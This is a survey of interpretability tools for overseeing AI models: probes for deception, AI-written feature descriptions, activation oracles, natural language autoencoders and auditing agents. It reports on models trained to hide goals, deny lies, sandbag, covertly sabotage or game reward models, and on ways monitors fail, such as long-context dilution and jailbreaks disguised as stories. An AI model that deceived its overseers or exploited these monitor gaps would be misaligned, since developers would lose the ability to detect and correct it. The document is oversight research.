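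Whether that advantage matters depends on the training questions. If they require only easy inferences, the simulator's running time stays modest, and translation is again slower if the predictor is large enough. Adding very hard inferences doesn't necessarily help, because something like an encrypted message would defeat both the simulator and the translator and so wouldn't make training favor either one. The developer would need questions that are hard for the simulator, easy for the translator and still possible for people to label. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and considered this approach more hopeful than the complexity penalty. A later version, which also counts the predictor's computation in the reporter's penalty, fails in the case of the robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal.

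A linear probe is almost as simple as a complexity penalty could make it. It has one weight per activation and an offset, which is far too few parameters to contain a model of a person. It could still behave like a human simulator if the language model has already computed what a person would believe and the probe reads that instead of the fact. This is quite possible, since language models learn by predicting what people write. A linear probe also can't express a fact that is a complicated function of the activations, and a developer who switches to a bigger probe loses some of the protection against human simulators.

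### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the problem of easy and hard cases experimentally in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. On addition questions with Bob's name, for example, the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

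The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice in them, and tested the probes on the hardest quarter with Bob. During training, a probe could learn either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two differ only when the prompt has Bob in it.

Most of the probes tracked the truth. Their scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors scored 0.53 against the correct answers, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

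The results depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's false output, even though they had performed well in training. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommended using the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best one. This rule worked reasonably well for the models they tested, but the difference between middle and later layers may not hold in other networks.

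This was encouraging evidence that easy labels can be enough, but the test was undemanding. The researchers knew the answers even to the hard questions, which were hard only compared with the easy ones, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. Most of the models learned those errors through a light form of training that changes relatively few numbers. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method recovered 69 per cent of the gap, compared with 76 per cent for the same models under light training.

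### Probes for deception

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, applied the method to lying in early 2025. Its researchers cut the last few words off true statements, leaving fragments such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They gave each fragment to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The fragment was the same both times, so any difference in the model's activations on it had to come from the instruction. They trained a linear probe on those activations from one layer and set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

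Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens (words or pieces of words), but Apollo's code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set on whole responses, the same probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies.

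The examples may also not have been lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have deceived its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions in a fiction, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Simpler errors also occur. In one dataset that *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines, models told to lie failed to do so in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on their size; one, for example, correctly named the beaver when asked which mammal builds a lodge.

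So far the labels have needed only ordinary knowledge, but a label such as "lie" is also a claim about what the model believes. If people could establish that claim only by following the model's reasoning, the probe would depend on human understanding of the model, which it was supposed to avoid.

Cooney and colleagues partly accept that dependence. They trained 13 models to hide and deny something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of inventing citations. To check that a denial was a lie, they kept only the cases where the model's written reasoning contradicted the denial. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. For example, a model that denied knowing the user's gender still used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. They acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already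 a form of lie detection. Their test could therefore include only lies that some method had already detected.

Even so, the probes did badly. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The median for Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies instilled by training. The median for a new probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection of cases favoured it. Apollo's probe also did no better than chance when a prompt told a model to hide the user's gender, so training alone does not explain its trouble with that kind of lie.

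### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), whose *Telling FIBS* was published in October by the research organisation FAR.AI. They avoid much of the labelling problem by training on "contextual falsehoods", in which an assistant contradicts something stated earlier in the same conversation, such as a search result. These can be labelled from the transcript alone, without working out what the model privately believes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, about half of them containing falsehoods, and trained both simple probes and larger ones that combine information from many layers and tokens.

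They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader cannot detect from the transcript. In the clearest case, two models give the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them has. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader could only guess which model is lying. The probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

This is some of the best evidence against the simplest version of the human simulator. A probe that had learned to report what a careful reader would conclude would have fitted the training labels perfectly but been useless here. The evidence about ontology mismatch is much weaker, because people chose the hidden goals and could describe them in a sentence.

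The results varied considerably between models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. These figures conflict less than they seem to with the near-chance accuracy that Cooney and colleagues found, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and even Apollo's probe scored 0.75 on it. But the larger probe's median of 0.91 is a real improvement.

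Asking the model did about as well on these eight. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely each model was to admit or deny lying when asked, and this also gave a median AUROC of 0.91. The probes had a clearer advantage in catching AI agents that were secretly working on a second task alongside the user's. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than another AI model did by reading the agent's actions. Some of the strongest commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many requests, so the comparison may overstate the probes' advantage.

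The probe did poorly on the model that underperforms at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to business customers, with 2 per cent false alarms, but only 2 per cent of the denials when the prompt said that the user was on the free tier. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal.

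That may well be correct, and the probe may be reading the model's belief accurately in both cases. But a developer who had tested the model as a free user and concluded that it had nothing to hide would still be wrong. Explaining misses this way is also risky, because if every miss counts as an absence of belief, no miss can be evidence that the detector failed.

### Probes on real traffic

The probes that companies use detect things that are easier to define. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the examples, which required knowing what an attack looks like but nothing about Gemini's internals.

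Their results show that a seemingly unimportant change in the input can make a probe fail badly. A linear probe that was trained on short prompts and averages over all the tokens missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks. It missed 99.13 per cent of attacks buried in very long stretches of computer code, because the average diluted a few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. A better design, also trained only on short prompts, scores short windows of tokens and takes the highest score. It missed 3.03 per cent of attacks in long prompts, but still missed 42 per cent of attacks that another AI had rewritten as stories to disguise them.

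In this case, the researchers knew what a long attack was and could produce as many as they needed. But when a model more capable than its overseers deceives them, people may be unable to produce the test that exposes the problem.

Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a system meant to stop people from extracting instructions for weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the system on real traffic for a month. The probe checked every conversation and passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a separate AI classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05 per cent. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness. An AI classifier also labelled the probe's training examples, so no person had to read each one.

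Probes like these easily meet the competitiveness standard. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is multiplying and adding them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

### Who reads the flags

A probe with a low error rate can still make too many errors to manage. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of deception with 1 per cent false alarms would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000. Such a probe would be better than most of the deception probes above.

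| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94 per cent. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all, or about nine hours for each real case. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

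One solution, Anthropic's, is to have a second AI system check the flags. If that system also caught 95 per cent of the true flags and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false ones, and if its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, which people could read in two days. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since a conversation that misleads one detector may well mislead another. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers.

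What a reviewer needs to understand to check a flag depends on what the probe flagged. If it flagged a request to write malware, a security expert can read the request and decide. If an agent says it ran the tests and the log shows it didn't, anyone who can read the log can decide. But if the model denies having a hidden goal, nothing in the conversation shows whether the denial is true. If the reviewer finds the denial convincing and clears the flag, human judgement overrides the probe in the very cases where the probe might have been more accurate, and the result would be much the same as using a human simulator.

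The developer could instead act on the flag without a review, as the SmartVault's owner does, but would have to accept the false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe would block 10,000 of every million honest conversations. An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38 per cent of traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say this rate, together with the computing power it needed, limited its use. Blocking may be more acceptable for a few dangerous actions, such as giving an agent access to a company's servers, than for everyday conversation.

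### The verdict under the five-step test

A developer might block an agent's action whenever a probe flags deception. The safety claim is then that the probe catches most deceptive actions. People choose the property to detect, label examples or write the labelling rules, set the threshold, and decide what happens when the probe flags something. To do this, they need to understand only the property and the probe's track record, so this use of a probe is compatible with the requirement.

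Using a probe stops being compatible with this approach if people can establish the labels only by following the model's reasoning, or if a reviewer has to follow that reasoning before anyone acts on a flag. Labels based on contradictions within a transcript avoid the first problem. Tests like those of Cooney and colleagues are harder to classify because they rely on reasoning the model writes in ordinary language. They would stop working if a model didn't reason in words people can read, and the developer would then have no comparable track record to cite.

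As with the SmartVault's reporter, the procedure would be the same for a model whose concepts no person shares, and larger models needn't require much more human effort. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same labelled transcripts for nine models of very different sizes, and detection mostly improved with model size. Reviewing flags takes more work as traffic grows, whatever the model's size.

How effectively probes track the truth has so far depended on the property they are meant to detect. They are good at spotting dangerous requests of familiar kinds, and promising for sabotage that an agent has been told to carry out. For goals that a model acquired in training, they range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, sometimes in the same model with a different user. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe a program can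 be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, if a network's weights could be scrambled in that way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The essay concludes that probes able to withstand an adversary will need to use information from the network's training. A developer who released a model because today's deception probes had found nothing would be meeting the requirement, but would have little reason to think the model was honest.

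## AI-written descriptions of what is inside a model

A probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect, while a description in words can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Since 2023, researchers have had AI models write millions of these descriptions, using two methods. In one, an explainer model reads passages that activate some part of a network and identifies what they have in common. In the other, the explainer model takes the activations themselves as input and describes their content.

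### Describing, predicting and scoring

The first method comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older one. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron was active, along with how strongly it activated, and writes a short description of what it responds to.
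2. GPT-4 then gets the description and a passage, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

If each word in "They were forced to retreat" is one token, a neuron's activations on the passage might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9. Given the description "words about going back", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8, which would score 0.97. Given "verbs in the past tense", it might predict 0, 6, 8, 0 and 0, which would score −0.40. A person doesn't have to read either description to find out which is better.

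Most of the descriptions were bad. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. But scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and used them to revise its first attempt.

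A high score could still be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether a neuron activates on all the text its description covers and on nothing else. They also changed the neuron's activation to see whether the described concept affected what the network did. Even the descriptions with the most confident scores had high error rates and little or no causal effect. OpenAI had warned that such descriptions capture only a correlation between text and activation and may fail on unfamiliar text.

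Later work mostly describes sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to turn a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from it. Each position in the longer list is a feature, which usually responds to a narrower range of text than a neuron does.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoders for two open models. For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 short passages with the active tokens marked. It described one feature's marked tokens as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often indicating a return or a reversal.

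Paulo and colleagues also developed scoring tests that need much less compute. A typical feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so they thought predicting whether a feature would be active mattered more than predicting how strongly. In one test, detection, a second model reads the description and a set of passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In another, fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Both tests agreed with people's ratings of the same descriptions about as well as OpenAI's original method or better. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the original method.

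Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's descriptions scored about as well as a person's, whereas GPT-4's had scored worse a year and a half earlier. The remaining errors depended partly on which passages the explainer was given. Descriptions based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were precise but missed weaker cases, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

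Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues think descriptions of effects may work better for very capable models. To say exactly when a feature is active, an explainer may have to repeat much of the model's computation, but the feature's effect on the output could still be simple.

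### What it costs to read everything

Anthropic found roughly 34 million features in a medium-sized model. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 567,000 hours, or about 280 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200, which would be $6,800 for 34 million. Checking the descriptions costs more. With Llama as the judge, detection scoring costs $588 per 100,000 features, or about $200,000 for all 34 million. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that a small project using the same software spent more per feature, with $5 going to describing 540 features and $45 to scoring the descriptions.

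| Who does the work | Describing 34 million features | Scoring the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at one minute each | 567,000 hours | – |
| AI, at the prices in Paulo and colleagues | $6,800 | $200,000 |
| AI, at the prices of the small project | $315,000 | $2.8 million |

The price depends heavily on which model is used. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection would cost about nine times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with Llama. Even so, the highest total in the table is about $3.1 million, whereas 567,000 hours of human work at $20 an hour would cost over $11 million. The work can also run on many machines at once. For a model with a billion features, a person would need over 8,000 years to describe them all, while AI descriptions would cost $200,000 at the lower price.

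However, these savings apply to writing the descriptions, not reading them. A person who spent five seconds on each of the 34 million would need another 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 years of full-time work. Reviewers can instead search the descriptions or look only at features that were active in a suspicious conversation. But a search for "deception" finds only the features that the explainer described in those terms.

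### Asking a model about activations

The second method, LatentQA, does not use the example passages. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced it in 2024. They needed activations whose content they already knew, so they produced them by giving the model chosen instructions. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about it. The target model processes a conversation under that instruction while the researchers record its activations. They then train an explainer to answer the question correctly from the activations.

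The explainer is usually a copy of the target model with some extra training. Its prompt contains the question and several placeholder tokens, and the software adds one recorded activation vector (the list of activations for one token) at each placeholder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use this formula:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the explainer's own activation vector at the placeholder, v is the recorded one, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer or model v came from.

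LatentQA did poorly on one important test. Other researchers trained models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and gave the explainer activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. LatentQA explainers did hardly better than chance, with no statistically significant difference. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) also reports a failed attempt to get LatentQA working for comparison from the published code and model.

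Karvonen and colleagues thought the training had been too narrow, so they kept LatentQA's questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. They also trained the explainer to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training on about a million examples took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. They called the trained explainers Activation Oracles.

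The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model follows hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. On the invented people, oracles for open models got 14 per cent of the facts right and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. These answers weren't in the text that the target model was reading, and the oracles had never trained on activations from a model altered in this way, so they must have got some information from the activations.

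An oracle that gets the secret word right 21 per cent of the time doesn't indicate which of its answers are guesses. Karvonen and colleagues say that it often answers when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a later safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the LatentQA data and the word-prediction task, and warns of "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. Someone with the transcript could answer the same way without looking inside the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a concept can be present in the activations without appearing in the oracle's answer, so an oracle's failure to mention deception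 is weak evidence that there is none.

### A list of concepts in the middle

An oracle's answer doesn't show what it was based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a two-part system meant to fix this. An encoder reads the target model's activations and passes on a short list of active concepts, 16 per token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a copy of the target model with some extra training, receives only that list and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so its list has to be useful for many different questions.

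Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder learns to predict the third. Afterwards they trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

In one test, researchers got a small Llama model to give dangerous instructions by wrapping the request in a story about a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request in half of the cases, while every other method, including asking the model itself, did so in less than 30 per cent. In another test, they gave the model the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". Asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to describe a clever trick it had not used, but the decoder often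 reported the shortcut.

The list also lets a person or a program check an answer. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, yet the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. This gives the decoder's answers some support, since the software that described the concepts had no access to those answers. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may fit many prompts.

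Passing everything through 16 concepts also loses information. For the most complicated attack, giving the decoder the raw activations instead of the list of concepts more than tripled the decoder's success. The quality of the concepts improved with more training text but began to level off past about 100 million tokens, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to keep it improving.

### Descriptions that another model can turn back into activations

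All of these explainers learn partly from questions whose answers somebody already has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such questions. In work at Anthropic published in May, they trained two copies of the target model together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original vector. Training lowers the squared distance between the two:

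loss = average of |h − reconstruction(z)|²

They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average vector. A score of 0 means that the description added nothing, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Initial training on summaries written by Claude brings the score to 0.3 to 0.4, and then training the two copies together raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

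The descriptions proved useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and they found some. In a separate experiment, Claude was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activation vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

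The researchers also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. The descriptions mentioned testing less often on ordinary traffic, and usually less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. These changes are what one would expect if the descriptions tracked what the model believed, though nobody can observe that belief directly.

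Individual statements in these descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable, as are those that recur over several tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. One possible reason is that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation vector without explaining it well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for this view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points to results from a very similar system that Chalnev developed independently. That system's descriptions identified the right activation vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying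 the same activations.

More recent results are somewhat encouraging. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to three models, each trained to hide a different word. The descriptions differed even though the prompt was the same, which text inversion can't explain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the hidden word for most of their test models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tries a richer training signal, because reconstructing one vector at a time may not reward everything worth describing.

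The verbalizer is as large as the target and writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing a whole transcript takes very roughly 500 times the computation of writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens. Unlike a probe, which can check every token with almost no computation, a verbalizer has to be saved for passages that something else has picked out.

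### What words can carry

A description in human words is limited to what those words can express. OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. If ontology mismatch is severe, this could be true of much of what a model represents.

An explainer faced with such a concept may write a description that predicts activations badly, and the low score will show that something is wrong. A description in familiar words that nearly fit is worse. In a mild example from Transluce's system, Llama assumed that a user was male, and two of the relevant concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Both descriptions may be accurate for the passages the explainer read, but a person searching for concepts about gender would overlook them.

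The reconstructions explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, so the English descriptions lose roughly a fifth to two fifths of it. Some of that loss comes from the length limit and imperfect training rather than from the limits of language. Variance also doesn't measure importance, and a small part of an activation vector could decide whether a plan is safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to describe its hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though other techniques can detect the trigger. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in July 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that the representations Claude can report on are a small set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing".

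Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because programs play it far better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy drops to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but it could also mean that the deeper layers discard information that is no longer needed to choose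 a move.

People may be able to learn a concept even if it is new to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent concepts, without deciding beforehand what the concepts should be. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and it contained information missing from human games. For each concept they kept, they collected chess positions that illustrate it, along with the solutions.

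Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions, and all four did better after a learning phase. Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept, and suggest that the concepts lie "at the frontier of human understanding".

This is evidence against the idea that people will never be able to learn what machines discover. But the grandmasters learned from puzzles and solutions, so it doesn't show that descriptions can convey such concepts. People often learn from examples in this way. A doctor may recognise a disease from experience without being able to say exactly how. An explainer could also supply well-chosen examples when it can't describe a concept in words.

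The result is much weaker evidence that people could learn all of a model's concepts. The researchers had discarded every concept that another AI agent couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw the hardest ones. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. Chess players can also find out which move was right, whereas there may be no answer to check for a concept that a model uses to plan a company's strategy or to mislead its overseers. Even if every concept were teachable, a safety case that required people to learn millions of them would not be competitive, since world champions needed a dedicated learning phase to make progress on a handful.

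### Descriptions for people and descriptions for programs

Suppose a developer releases a model because reviewers read the descriptions of its features and found nothing about deceiving users. AI does most of the work that made hand tracing so slow, but the reviewers still have to follow the model's reasoning, so this use breaks the requirement for the same reason that hand tracing does. The reviewers would have no way to notice a concept that the descriptions left out or replaced with a familiar one.

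People can still use descriptions as warnings or leads, as happened with the faulty translations. Somebody became suspicious after reading the descriptions, but the developer could then confirm the fault by looking at the training data, and the case for fixing it didn't depend on the descriptions being right.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test in which only another program uses the descriptions. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to judge hidden facts about a text, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. They gave the model either the text or descriptions of four to eight activation vectors that it had produced while reading the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, and measuring this did not require anyone to read the descriptions.

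A developer could build a safety check in the same way. A verbalizer would describe an agent's activations, a second model would judge whether the descriptions indicated sabotage, and the system would block the action if they did. People would choose what to look for and measure how often the check caught sabotage they had planted. This use is compatible with the requirement for the same reason that a probe is, and would remain so even if the descriptions turned into gibberish, as long as the second model could still use them. Something similar happened in early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where some verbalizers that had not first been trained on summaries produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The verbalizers they later used show little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French does little harm.

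These checks aren't necessarily effective just because they can work without human understanding. The model that writes a description and the model that reads it both learned language from people, so the description may omit an unfamiliar concept whether a person or a model reads it. A probe doesn't have to put what it detects into words, which may be one reason probes classified activations better in Chalnev's tests. Descriptions are more flexible, because the model reading them can look for something new without new labelled examples.

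An explainer's answer can also be compatible when a person reads it. If an oracle reports that a model's secret word is "tree", the reader needs to know what a secret word is and how often the oracle is right. The oracle then has the same role as the SmartVault's reporter, and the owner can act on its answer without following any reasoning. But at the accuracy Karvonen and colleagues measured for secret words, the answer would be wrong about four times in five. Another problem is telling whether the answer comes from the target model's knowledge or the explainer's own. Anthropic has already begun giving descriptions to AI agents that investigate other models. These agents can search and compare far more descriptions than a person could read.

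## AI agents that audit other models

Researchers can use a probe or an explainer model to answer a question about one set of activations, but somebody still has to choose the conversations, decide what to ask and interpret the answers. Developers increasingly give this work to auditing agents, which are AI agents that use a set of tools to investigate another model and report what they find. Anthropic used them for the system cards, or safety reports, that it published with Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

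### How an audit works

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describe three such agents, built at Anthropic. An audit by the most general one, the investigator, goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent a target model, some tools and an instruction, such as to find out whether the target has a hidden goal. The tools let the agent talk to the target, search its training data and read its internals.
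2. The agent looks for something odd and forms a hypothesis. In one audit, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often.
3. The agent tests the hypothesis. In this case it checked, and the target did.
4. The agent reports to a person or to another program, which may score the report or combine it with others.

The last step, in which a person uses the agent's report, largely determines whether an audit meets the requirement. The person may act on the report because such agents have usually been right about faults that researchers planted, in which case the agent has the same role as the SmartVault's reporter. But if the person has to judge from evidence in the report whether the target's reasoning is innocent, the safety claim again depends on human understanding.

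### The hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic tested human auditors with a game. One team planted a fault in a model, and four other teams, who didn't know what the fault was, tried to find it.

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The fault concerned reward models, which score a model's responses during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Behaviors such as adding chocolate to recipes were symptoms of an underlying objective, which was to do whatever the model believed a reward model would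 score highly, even when it knew the score was a mistake.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But people can't play the same game twice, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so Bricken and colleagues gave the task to their investigator agent in July 2025. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick to its first idea, so they ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

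Four agents would have reached about 43 per cent if their runs had been independent and pooling had never lost a correct answer. Pooling many agents therefore helped less than it might have, perhaps because they made similar mistakes or because correct findings got lost among wrong ones. Both success rates may also be lower in other audits, since the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

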